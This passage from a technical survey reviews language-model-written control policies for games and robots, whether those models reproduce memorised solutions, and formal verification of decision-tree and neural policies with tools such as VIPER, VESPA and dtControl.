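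*AutoHarness* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 16 one-player text games. Test runs in which GPT-5.2 chose the actions cost about $640, while a Python policy written by a smaller model cost almost nothing to run. The experiment left out two-player games because a good policy for these games often has to search through an opponent's possible replies, which is much harder to write as a program.

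The searches in Karel need a small language designed in advance, whereas a language model can write the policy in Python. Using Python gives up the protection of a restricted grammar. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no procedure can verify every program in a general-purpose language, although many individual programs are simple enough to check.

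The search also needs far less interaction with the environment than standard reinforcement learning. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro Python descriptions of the states, actions and reward, but not of how the environment responds to actions. The model wrote ten candidate policies per round and received the best one's results. On 15 of 19 tasks, the resulting policy matched or beat the best standard reinforcement-learning method, and on 11 the search used less than a tenth of the interaction.

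The saving comes from the model's prior, meaning its tendency to propose some programs more often than others. Random search in Karel also has a prior, but it fits in a short, inspectable table of probabilities. A language model's prior depends on billions of weights and on training text that outsiders cannot search. That prior may include general knowledge of control, a published solution to the same task, or both.

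### Drafting a program and then searching near it

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, kept the Karel language and used GPT-4 only to supply starting points. GPT-4 had seen little Karel code, so they asked it to write restricted Python and then translate the result. On the staircase task, this raised the share of programs that would run from 45% to 89%. Here is one of its drafts for DoorKey, the two-room task on which earlier searches stuck at 0.5:

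```
while no marker here:
    if front is clear: move
    else: turn left
pick up marker
turn left
while no marker here:
    if front is clear: move
    else: turn left
put marker
```

The program has the right outline, which is to find the key, pick it up, find the goal and put a marker there, but it moves the robot poorly. The robot goes straight and turns left at walls, so it ends up circling the edge of the room and can miss a key in the middle. After picking up the key, the robot passes the open door unless it happens to be facing the door.

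Liu and colleagues repaired such drafts with hill climbing. The search tries $k$ variants of the current program at each step, and $k$ grows as the search uses up its budget:

$$\log_2 k=(1-r)\log_2 32+r\log_2 2048$$

As $r$ rises from 0 to 1, $k$ increases from 32 to 2,048, reaching 256 at $r = 0.5$. A good draft may need only a small repair, which a narrow search finds with little computation. Harder tasks get a wider search later. The exact schedule seems unimportant, since eight versions gave no significant differences.

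With these starting points, the search solved DoorKey after trying about 500,000 programs, while hill climbing from random programs had not solved it after a million. By the end of the budget, it was significantly better than plain hill climbing on eight of ten Karel tasks, all except Harvester and CleanHouse. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to revise its own DoorKey programs, with their scores or a record of the robot's moves as feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two of five rounds. GPT-4 could supply the two-stage outline that random edits rarely find, but it needed ordinary search to solve the task.

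### Telling the model what went wrong

Later methods left the revising to the language model and gave it better feedback. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* introduces MLES, which keeps a pool of 16 Python programs. At each step, MLES selects parents from the pool, with better programs more likely to be chosen, and asks the model for a new program. Sometimes it asks for a different strategy or for one that generalises what several parents share. At other times it asks the model to correct a fault or adjust a constant, and includes images of the parent's behaviour. On LunarLander, for example, a score of −100 shows that the craft crashed, and an image can also show that it drifted sideways first.

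MLES builds on Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which uses code and scores but not the images. All the methods below had the same number of environment resets, and the two evolutionary ones started from the same simple policy. The scores come from test episodes. On LunarLander, a score above 1 means every landing succeeded, and on Car Racing, 100 means a complete lap of every track.

| Policy | LunarLander | Car Racing |
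|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.653 | 17.6 |
| EoH | 0.776 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 0.819 | 96.4 |
| PPO | 0.846 | 94.5 |

The images helped on both tasks, and the finished programs came close to PPO. The starting policy also mattered a great deal for GPT-4o-mini. Without it, the model reached only 0.667 on the LunarLander training episodes after 2,000 requests, barely above the 0.629 that the unaltered starting policy scores. GPT-5-mini reached 1.013 without a starting policy, apparently because it already had the knowledge that a person had to supply to GPT-4o-mini.

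*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods on LunarLander, with about 45 calls to GPT-4o each. FunSearch, which shows the model a series of programs from worse to better, averaged a return of 9, and EoH averaged 6. EvoEngineer, which adds episode statistics, a description of failures and hints about the task, averaged 67. The experiment does not separate the effect of the feedback from that of the hints, which are another way for the designer to supply part of the solution.

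With 200 calls and about a million environment steps, EvoEngineer produced a 59-line program that succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO after the same number of steps. This is weak evidence that the program lands better. Guo and colleagues scored each program on ten episodes, so the difference may be a single episode. They also counted an episode as a success only if its return reached 200, so a safe landing that wastes fuel can count as a failure. The program's failed episodes scored far below that threshold on average. Its average return was 144, compared with 214 for PPO, and if 70% of its episodes earned at least 200, the rest averaged 12 at most.

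The program is easy to follow. The excerpt that Guo and colleagues print divides the descent into three altitude ranges and fires the main engine when the craft falls faster than the limit for its range, which is 1.0 high up, 0.5 in the middle and 0.2 near the ground. An engineer who wanted gentler landings could tell which of these limits to change.

### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

Language models are weak at choosing the numbers in the programs they write. A program with the right structure can score badly because one constant is wrong, and the search may then discard it. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera et al., 2025) uses a separate optimiser to choose the numbers. Every number in a new program becomes an adjustable parameter. Before the program is scored, an evolution strategy makes 100 rounds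 of random changes to these parameters and keeps the changes that raise the return. A small language model, with 7 billion parameters, is given the best programs so far and proposes new structures.

| Task | Numbers from the language model | Numbers from the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah | 159 | 252 |
| Quadruped | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 (a four-legged robot) | 34 | 153 |

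The results in both columns used the same computing time. The gains were largest on the legged robots, which have up to twelve joints to coordinate. This agrees with Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's results, where the language model chose the constants itself. Their policies did well on robot-arm tasks whose actions are movements of the gripper, but did worse than standard methods on MuJoCo tasks, whose actions are the torques at each joint. MuJoCo is a physics simulator that researchers often use for walking and running robots.

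Bosio and colleagues' programs are all under 35 lines, but some are harder to read than they look. The ball-in-cup program adjusts the cup's height only if the absolute value of a distance is greater than −7.763, which is always true because an absolute value is never negative. The optimiser had changed a working threshold into one that has no effect. Without this test and a similar one, the policy is just two linear formulas.

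The cheetah program has a worse problem, a misleading variable name. According to its opening comment, the observation holds eight positions followed by nine velocities, but the code stores the fourth to sixth numbers, which are positions, as `vel`. Anyone who trusted the name would think that the first joint responds to speed. Such errors survive because selection depends only on return, which a wrong variable name does not affect.

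### Code to Control on Atari

In Code to Control, the language model writes the complete program for Atari games, including its constants. For MuJoCo robots, an optimiser fits the constants.

In the Atari experiments, separate software converts each frame into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. Claude Haiku 4.5 is given this list, the available actions and general advice on writing controllers, but not the game's rules or a demonstration. It writes a program, which plays one episode. The model is then given the program, its score and a record of that episode, and writes a revision. This continues for 20 episodes. Each revision starts from the latest program, even if an earlier one was better, and the software keeps a separate copy of the best.

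One run of Pong shows the process well. An early program moved the paddle towards the ball's present height and stayed still when it was within 8 pixels. It scored −8, and the record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The next program was, in short:

```
predicted_y = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if paddle.y < predicted_y - 4:      move down
elif paddle.y > predicted_y + 4:    move up
else:                               stay
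```

Suppose the ball and paddle are both at height 100, and the ball is moving down by 3 pixels per step. The old program waits three steps, until the ball is 9 pixels below the paddle, before it moves. The new program moves immediately toward 115, where the ball will be in five steps. The new program scored +18. Aiming ahead was not entirely the model's idea, because the standard prompt for every game includes advice to act on where things are going instead of where they are.

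This policy is very easy to read. Its code shows that it ignores bounces off the walls and that the paddle follows the ball even while the ball is moving away. It needs only two comparisons, far fewer than VIPER's high-scoring Pong trees, because one multiplication replaces many thresholds on position and velocity. However, one comment incorrectly describes a prediction about 10 steps ahead, while the code uses 5.

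Ahmed and colleagues report that programs written by a language model outscore PPO on all six Atari games tested when PPO trains for 100,000 steps. With 20 million steps, PPO overtakes the programs on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but the programs stay ahead on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps, and the Pong program took 25,312 steps and seven calls to the language model.

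Each run is scored by its best single episode, and these scores are medians over three runs. This overstates the typical performance of any policy whose score varies, because one lucky episode out of twenty determines the run's score. A user would care more about the average over many new episodes with the chosen program fixed.

Scores also varied erratically from one revision to the next. Across 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best so far in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter below the previous episode. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each program plays only once. Half of the runs found their best program by about the fifth episode, though some were still improving at the nineteenth. None of the programs crashed or returned an invalid action. The usual failure was that a working program replaced a better one, so the separate copy of the best program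 is essential.

Ahmed and colleagues also changed the physics of Flappy Bird after development and refitted only a program's constants. This restored full survival in three of the five cases where the original program had failed. Refitting did not work for reversed gravity, where flapping pushes the bird the wrong way and the program needs different logic.

### A readable list and an unreadable matrix

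The MuJoCo version divides the work differently. Claude Opus 4.8 sees some transitions from random actions and writes a feature map $\phi$, a short program that computes 14 quantities from the observation $o$ and the time step $t$. The action is then

$$a=\mathrm{clip}\big(W\,\hat\phi(o,t),\;a_{\min},\;a_{\max}\big)$$

The hat means that the software rescales each feature by its running average and spread. $W$ is a matrix with one row per motor and one column per feature, and "clip" keeps each torque within the permitted range. Augmented random search fits $W$ by making small random changes to all the weights and moving towards those that give higher returns. The language model writes six feature maps for each task without access to any returns, and the best of the fitted controllers is kept.

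Ahmed and colleagues compare the results with methods that plan ahead, including a planner that has access to the true simulator.

| Task | Code to Control | Planner with true simulator | Distance in the reported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 893 | 212.6 m |
| Swimmer | 321 | 318 | 12.8 m |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 335 | 3.1 m |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 229 | 1.5 m |
| Humanoid | 473 | 1,861 | −0.4 m |

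These returns don't reliably show how far a robot travelled. Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid give a reward for every step without a fall, so a robot can earn a lot by standing. The Humanoid controller collected 512 points for staying up, more than its total return, and ended slightly behind where it started. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such bonus, and their controllers do move forward.

The MuJoCo results lack a PPO baseline. Ringer and Tokic's HalfCheetah tree and the network it copied both scored well above 3,959, though the set-ups may differ. The MuJoCo results also lack a run of the same random search on the raw observations. Earlier work found that random search over plain linear policies competes with reinforcement learning on these robots, so some or even most of the HalfCheetah result may come from the search rather than the written features.

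HalfCheetah is also a hard test of readability. Each of its 14 features makes sense alone. One measures the body's pitch, another adds the joint angles of the back leg, and another is a sine wave that can time a gait. But every feature affects each of the six motors, so $W$ has 84 weights. A positive weight on pitch in the row for the back thigh does not mean that the thigh pushes when the body tips forward, because the same sum has 13 other terms, many of which change at the same time. Working out one action takes 84 multiplications after rescaling every feature, and an episode has 1,000 actions.

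The feature names can mislead too. The program computes the feature named "forward velocity" as $\tanh(v_x)$, which levels off near 1. Its value is 0.995 at 3 metres per second and 0.9999 at 5. The robot averages 4.25 metres per second, so before rescaling this feature hardly distinguishes one running speed from another. How much of the difference the rescaling restores depends on numbers outside the printed program, and the appendix prints the feature map without $W$.

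A reader can still learn some general facts from the weights. Ahmed and colleagues found that the larger weights are mostly on features of the robot's current state, with smaller ones on the sine and cosine terms, so the robot is not simply repeating a fixed rhythm. Most people could not learn this much from a neural policy's weights. But these facts describe the policy as a whole and do not let anyone predict the next torque, so the controller is more like the linear policies described earlier than like the Pong program.

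### Has the model seen the answer?

Pong and LunarLander have been standard test tasks for years, so a language model's training text may well include working solutions. If the model reproduces one, the policy's measured return is still valid, because it comes from running the policy. But copying would undermine the claim that these methods learn from little experience, since the solution would depend on experience other people had already gained. It would also give less reason to expect success on a new task.

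Language models sometimes reproduce information from their training data in the policies they write. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill checked the programs for this and found one that copied a maze layout from public documentation, so they switched to a layout of their own. They also tested five randomly generated grid worlds that no training text could contain. The language model's policies matched the best standard methods, although neither the policies nor those methods solved two of the worlds. For these grid worlds, the model wrote well-known planning algorithms, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path method, which the policy runs again at every step. The model applied a general technique it had already learned to an unfamiliar map, as a human programmer would. Such a policy's code can be clear even when its next action is hard to predict without running the search.

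Liu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 could not have memorised the best programs for the harder Karel tasks, because those programs appeared in 2024 and its training data ended in December 2023. When they asked GPT-4 to list the ten tasks, only one of its descriptions was close. This check is weak, because a model can be influenced by text it cannot recite, and Karel has long been a teaching language with many published exercises. Their search also did better than plain hill climbing on two new tasks of their own. The DoorKey draft is perhaps better evidence against memorisation, because a memorised solution would have gone through the door.

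Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) give the model even more information. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, a coding agent reads the environment's source code, including the transition and reward rules, before it writes a policy. They report that the programs match or beat conventional reinforcement learning on a range of benchmarks with much less interaction. They count every step whose outcome the agent can see, and they run the final tests on random seeds it has never seen, but the total leaves out everything the agent learned by reading the code. OMDT had a similar advantage when it received a full table of transition probabilities. The approach also depends on having source code to read, which is always available for a simulated benchmark but not for a physical robot's surroundings.

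## What can be proved about a readable policy

The returns quoted so far are averages over test episodes, which can be high even when a policy fails from a few starting states. Verification can rule out such failures by proving mathematically that a policy has a given property for every state in a given set. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER mainly to produce trees that a solver could verify.

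### Five properties

| Property | Definition | Example in cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness at a point | $\pi(s)=\pi(s_0)$ for every $s$ within $\varepsilon$ of $s_0$ | Small errors in the readings don't change this push |
| Safety for $n$ steps | $s_t$ is safe for every $t\le n$ | The pole stays within 12° for 200 steps |
| Reaching a goal | $s_t$ is in the goal set for some $t\le n$ | The cart gets to a marked spot within 200 steps |
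| Stability | $s_t$ approaches a target state as $t$ grows | The pole settles upright |
| Safety without a time limit | $s_t$ is safe for every $t$ | The pole never falls |

The last four have to hold from every starting state in some stated set.

Robustness concerns only the policy, so it can be proved without any equations for the environment. But robustness alone guarantees little. A cart-pole policy that always pushes left is perfectly robust, and the pole falls after about nine steps. The other properties depend on both the policy and the environment. Neither safety nor stability implies the other. A pole that rocks forever between 5° left and 5° right is safe but not stable. If the pole instead swings out to 20° before it settles, it is stable but not safe.

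A proof that a policy stays safe forever usually relies on an invariant, which is a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the policy never leaves. Infinitely many steps cannot be checked one by one, but it is enough to show that a single step from any state in the set ends in the set.

### One action per box

Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a box in state space. In the three-test cart-pole tree from the beginning, one leaf covers all states with $\theta>0$ and $\omega>-0.15$, whatever the cart's position and velocity, and the action is always "push right". Because the policy is constant within a leaf, a verifier only has to deal with the environment's equations there. A network with two layers of 64 neurons has far more possible cases, because each neuron can be on or off. This allows up to $2^{128}$ patterns, although most never occur.

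Robustness shows the advantage of boxes best, because a person can compute it by hand. Suppose a tree reads two features and chooses "stay" at the point (0.2, 0.5). Another leaf holds "up" and covers the states with $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2<0.4$. To get there, $x_1$ has to rise by 0.3 and $x_2$ has to fall by 0.1. Both can change at once and only the larger change counts, so the leaf is 0.3 away. If no other leaf with a different action is closer, the tree's action stays the same for any errors below 0.3. In general,

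$$\varepsilon(s_0)=\min_{\ell:\,a_\ell\ne\pi(s_0)}\;\max_i\; g_i(s_0,\ell)$$

where $a_\ell$ is the action in leaf $\ell$ and $g_i$ is the distance that feature $i$ has to move to satisfy the leaf's tests.

Bastani and colleagues use a linear programme to compute the distance from a point to each leaf. Their paper prints it as a maximisation of $\varepsilon$, but it has to be a minimisation, because a leaf within 0.3 of a point is also within every larger distance, so $\varepsilon$ could grow without limit.

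Oblique tests need slightly more arithmetic. For the rule that pushes right when $3\theta+\omega>0$, the sum is 0.05 at the earlier state with $\theta=0.10$ and $\omega=-0.25$. If each reading can be off by as much as $\delta$, the sum can change by as much as $4\delta$, so the action is guaranteed to stay the same only if $\delta$ is below 0.0125.

For the Atari Pong tree with 769 nodes, Bastani and colleagues computed the robustness $\varepsilon$ at five random states. It ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each computation took under 2.9 seconds. The much larger tree from plain DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state. A single $\varepsilon$ is a crude measure because the inputs include positions, velocities and accelerations, and an error of 1 means something different for each.

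### Proofs for toy Pong and cart-pole

VIPER's strongest proof covers games of any length in the toy version of Pong described earlier. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 long, and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so the ball needs at most 40 steps to cross the screen and come back. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetical constraints, to search for a game in which the ball starts in the top half and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such game exists, the policy never loses, because the same argument applies each time the ball returns to the top half.

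The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a losing game. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined the game by hand and found two repairs. They could add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the original action was clearly bad, or they could lengthen the paddle from 8 to 9, which changes the game rather than the policy. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under 5 seconds.

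The network that the tree copied did not lose that game, but Bastani and colleagues could not determine whether it loses others.

The safety proof for cart-pole is much weaker. It covers the three-node tree for the variant in which the cart also has to move right. It shows that from every start with all four readings between −0.05 and 0.05, the pole stays within a chosen angle for ten steps. Z3 verified this in 1.5 seconds. At 0.02 seconds per step, the proof covers only a fifth of a second of balancing, but that is long enough to rule out a policy that only ever pushes one way. The proof also replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is good when the pole is near upright.

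A longer proof by the same method soon requires a lot of computation, because each step adds another copy of the tree and the equations to the formula. Even a tree with two leaves allows 1,024 sequences of actions over ten steps, and about $10^{60}$ over 200.

Bastani and colleagues needed a different policy to prove stability, because neither the extracted tree nor its network was stable. A perfect score requires only that the pole stays up. They copied the teacher mentioned earlier, a controller computed from the equations of motion, into a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf. They then looked for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity $V(s)$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing along the system's path. If one exists, the state has to approach the target.

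The search took 3.9 seconds and found a region that includes every state with all four readings within 0.03 of zero. The standard starting states have readings up to 0.05 from zero, so the guaranteed box doesn't cover all of them. The proof makes little use of the tree, because it concerns only the linear formula in the leaf around the upright position. A rigorous version must also choose a region from which the system stays within that leaf until it settles, because a different formula applies outside it.

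### Following boxes through time

Reachability analysis avoids the single large formula. It starts with the set $S_0$ of starting states and computes, step by step, the set of states that the agent could be in:

$$S_{i+1}=\{f(s,\pi(s)) : s\in S_i\}$$

Here $f$ gives the next state. If no set up to $S_n$ contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for $n$ steps.

Suppose a puck slides along a line with position $p$ and velocity $u$. At each step, $p$ changes by $u$, and a push changes $u$ by 1. A decision tree pushes the puck left when $p>0$ and right otherwise. The puck starts with $p$ between −1 and 1 and $u$ between 0 and 1.

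1. The threshold at 0 cuts the starting box in two, and each half now has a single action.
2. In the left half, the push adds 1 to the velocity, so $u$ ends up between 1 and 2. The new position is the old position plus the old velocity, so it lies between −1 and 1.
3. In the right half, $u$ ends up between −1 and 0, and $p$ between 0 and 2.
4. The first of these new boxes straddles the threshold, so the next step cuts it again.

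The first new box includes the corner $p=1$, $u=1$. To get there, the puck would need an old velocity of 0 and an old position of 1, which is outside the left half. The states it can reach form a slanted shape with half the area of the box. Including unreachable states in this way is called over-approximation. A verdict of "safe" is still a proof, since the boxes contain every reachable state, but a verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm, because the unsafe state could lie in a corner that the puck never reaches.

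*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier of this kind for axis-aligned trees. To save memory, it drops any box that lies inside another box with the same action, which doesn't affect the verdict. It can also use zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with slanted sides. Zonotopes follow linear motion exactly, but when a tree's threshold cuts one, the pieces are no longer zonotopes and must be enclosed in new ones. Boxes can be cut exactly but only approximate the motion. The paper uses boxes for cart-pole, where the trees switch actions often, and zonotopes for MountainCar, where position and velocity are closely linked.

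### High return with hidden failures

A near-maximum return on cart-pole does not guarantee that a verifier can prove a tree safe, even though the task gives points only while the state is safe. König and colleagues trained 21 trees with VIPER and selected the three that averaged at least 490 out of 500, along with three high-scoring trees from SYMPOL. The verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27.

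The VIPER tree of depth 10 passes the ten-step check, as do the other five. But when König and colleagues ran it from 100 million random starting states, it failed within 200 steps from 12 of them.

A test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start. A tester would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The rate still matters if people use the policy often enough. If 10,000 machines each started ten times a day, there would be a failure about every twelve weeks.

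This is a new tree, trained with VIPER on the standard task. Its failure does not contradict Bastani and colleagues' proof, which covered a different tree and only the first ten steps, but it shows that safety over those ten steps guarantees little about the next 190. Of the 21 VIPER trees, 20 failed from at least one of the 100 million starts. The verifier did not prove the remaining tree safe for 200 steps, but it found no real failure either.

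### Training on counterexamples

A failed proof also gives the region of states that led to the violation, and a learner can train on it. VESPA, the method that König and colleagues propose, repeats three steps:

1. Verify the tree until some box contains an unsafe state.
2. Trace the unsafe part of that box back through the recorded actions, by ten steps in cart-pole, to a region where a better policy could still recover.
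3. Train the tree for another 100,000 steps with PPO, starting half the episodes in such regions and half in the usual starting states.

The new tree replaces the old one only if it does at least as well in the proof. As a control, König and colleagues ran the same loop with all episodes starting in the usual states.

| Measure | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, mean steps verified | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
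| Cart-pole, mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Cart-pole, runs stopped by the memory limit | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| MountainCar, runs proved | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar, mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

In cart-pole, two rounds with the counterexamples did as well as ten without them. But no run proved a tree safe for all 200 steps, and most stopped because the verifier ran out of memory. The final proofs covered 92.7 steps on average, which is less than two seconds of balancing but about nine times as long as earlier proofs for trees on this task.

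König and colleagues calculated the starting figure of 63.8 only from trees for which the verifier reached a verdict of "unsafe" before running out of memory, so it doesn't describe a typical tree. This restriction excluded 13 training runs. False alarms also lower the figure. In a separate check, they split the part of the starting box that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, every small box stayed safe for longer than the original had.

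The fall in return from 496 to 423 may be due more to the training set-up than to a trade-off between safety and return. Training episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps, so training did not reward the tree for keeping the pole up after step 200. That can't be the full explanation, since the control had the same limit and its return fell much less. The median with counterexamples was still 492, so a minority of runs account for most of the fall.

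On MountainCar, the property to prove is that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every standard starting position. Most of the success came from further training combined with the verifier's choice of which trees to keep, since the control, which had no counterexamples, got 46 proofs and counterexamples added only seven. In a separate test, 98.6% of the starting intervals without a proof contained a start from which the car missed the goal, so false alarms were rare.

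MountainCar suits this method unusually well because the car always starts at rest, so the starting states form a line. König and colleagues cut that line into 16,384 short intervals and verified them one at a time. Cart-pole's starting state has four variables, so cutting each range into just 11 parts would give 14,641 boxes, each still fairly wide.

### Continuous time and tree ensembles

All these proofs check the state once per step. A real pole also moves between steps, and it could tip past the limit and return before the next check. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) therefore models an environment that moves continuously while the tree reads the state at fixed intervals. In its cart-pole example, the interval is 0.02 seconds, and the three-leaf tree pushes left if $\theta\le-0.014$ or $\omega\le-0.201$ and right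 otherwise.

Schilling and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable even when the environment has the simplest kind of dynamics, so no algorithm can settle every case. With a finite time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm exists but probably needs exponential time in the worst case. A system can therefore be hard to analyse even when the tree controlling it is easy to read. König and colleagues describe Schilling's method as moving sets of states through the tree in continuous time. They also report that earlier MountainCar proofs, including Schilling's, cover only 15% to 30% of the standard starting positions.

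Tree ensembles are harder to verify than single trees. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so the action depends on which leaf the state reaches in each tree. Ten trees with eight leaves each allow up to $8^{10}$ combinations, or about a billion. Each combination still corresponds to a box, but listing them all is impractical.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) groups states by the answers to a set of true-or-false questions. For cart-pole, the questions might be whether the pole leans right and whether it is falling quickly, which gives four groups. Veritas, a solver made for tree ensembles, computes which groups the policy can reach from each group in one step. If no chain of groups leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe however long it runs. A chain of groups may not match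 any real path, so the method can raise false alarms. Finer questions remove some of them.

### Trees compared with networks

To compare the tree with neural networks, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex, a neural network verifier, on the five Pong states from their robustness test. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Verifying the tree took less than 2.9 seconds per state.

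This test did not compare the tree and the network on equal terms. The network was trained separately on the same numbers as the tree, and was not the tree's teacher, which takes images. Something other than the policies' form may therefore explain part of the difference in how hard they are to check. Reluplex also had to run four times per state to locate the network's nearest change of action to within 0.1, while the distance computed for the tree is practically exact. The test is from 2018, and Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, say that network verifiers have improved dramatically over a decade.

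A fairer comparison would write the same policy in both forms. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) does this by converting networks into oblique trees that choose exactly the same actions. The method works for networks whose neurons output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with one hidden unit, $h=\max(0,x_1)$, which gives three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and $h$. If $x_1\le0$, the unit is off and the first action has the highest score. If $x_1>0$, $h=x_1$ and the third action has the highest score once $x_1$ exceeds 0.001. The tree therefore tests $x_1>0$ and then $x_1>0.001$. In larger networks, each test checks whether a neuron is on, given the earlier results, or which of two actions has the higher score. The method creates a branch only if some input can reach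 it.

The conversion took less than a minute for every network tested. The upper bound on the tree's size grows as a power of the network's width, and the exponent depends on the number of inputs. For a network with four inputs and two hidden layers, the exponent is eight, so the method is practical mainly for small networks with few inputs.

With this exact match, the tree form made verification up to 21 times faster on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. These gains are far smaller than the Reluplex comparison suggests. Long cart-pole proofs also remained difficult. When Chang and colleagues put all the steps into one formula, they couldn't verify any controller of either form past ten steps within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). They reached 25 steps by computing one reachable box at a time.

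A converted tree is no easier to read than its network, since it can have many leaves and a weighted sum in every test. Chang and colleagues suggest using the tree only for the proof and running the network, which loses no return.

Proofs about networks no longer require copying the network once per step either. Mandal and colleagues train a second network, a certificate $V$, whose value must be at most $\beta$ in every starting state and at least $\alpha$ in every unsafe state, with $\alpha > \beta$. From any non-goal state where $V$ is at most $\beta$, the controller's next step must lower $V$ by at least $\epsilon$. The agent can never reach an unsafe state, because $V$ would have to rise first. If $V$ also has a lower limit, the agent must eventually reach the goal. With $\beta=10$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and a lower limit of 0, it gets there within 20 steps. The verifier only has to check single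 steps. Mandal and colleagues used this method to prove properties of a neural controller for a simulated spacecraft.

Grouping states by true-or-false questions was also applied to neural policies first. As Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) note in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, the grouping lets the solver check one network decision at a time instead of a whole sequence. More recently, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, extended the grouping method to random environments, and *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* extended certificates to random environments in continuous time.

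Verification is no longer limited to readable policies, but trees still take less computation to verify, and this advantage is clearest for small policies with few inputs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys verification methods for learned robot policies, most of which are networks, and argues that the complexity that makes these policies capable also limits how confident people can be in them.

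### Proving first and compressing afterwards

Some researchers work in the opposite direction, first computing a provably optimal policy and then looking for a small tree that keeps the guarantee. Like the exact optimisation methods described earlier, this requires a full model with finitely many states. A model checker, a program that analyses every state of such a model, returns the policy as a table with one action per state. The table can have millions of rows, and the dtControl tools turn it into a tree.

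Earlier versions reproduced the table exactly, including its choices in states that hardly matter. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, allow a small loss instead. With $V$ as the best possible value from the starting state $\bar s$, and $V^{\mathcal T}$ as the value under tree $\mathcal T$, the tree has to satisfy

$$|V^{\mathcal T}(\bar s)-V(\bar s)|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the user chooses. For a goal-reaching task, the value is the probability of reaching the goal.

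In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Whatever direction it chooses, it slides south 10% of the time. A tree that represents the optimal policy exactly has 33 nodes. Leaving out states that don't affect the result reduces it to 21. With a tolerance of 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the policy is simply to go up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down. This is slightly worse than the optimal policy because the robot can slide into an obstacle on the way up.

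When a policy is compressed into a tree, the tree cannot choose freely among actions with the same optimal value, because some combinations of these actions never reach the goal. Suppose two neighbouring states each have one action that leads to the goal and one that leads to the other state. All four actions have the optimal value of 1, because the robot can always go to the goal later. But a tree that picks the second action in both states sends the robot back and forth forever. The tool therefore allows only those optimal actions that have some chance of bringing the robot closer to the goal.

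Other shortcuts can break the guarantee, so the tool checks the result when it uses them. For example, it replaces a test and its two leaves with a single leaf, runs the model checker on the smaller tree, and keeps the change only if the loss stays within $\varepsilon$.

With a tolerance of 0.01, Kinská and colleagues got trees with a single node for nearly half of their 38 benchmarks. A tree with one node can still behave differently in different states, because the policy picks an available action at random when the leaf's action isn't available. Even so, the result suggests that many of these standard tasks require very few real decisions.

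dtPaynt, from *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, searches for the shallowest tree that meets the requirement instead of compressing a table. It timed out on most of Kinská and colleagues' benchmarks. The hybrid dtNESt uses dtPaynt to shrink parts of a dtControl tree, but on 23 of the 38 benchmarks, its trees were at least twice as large as those from dtControl 2+ε.

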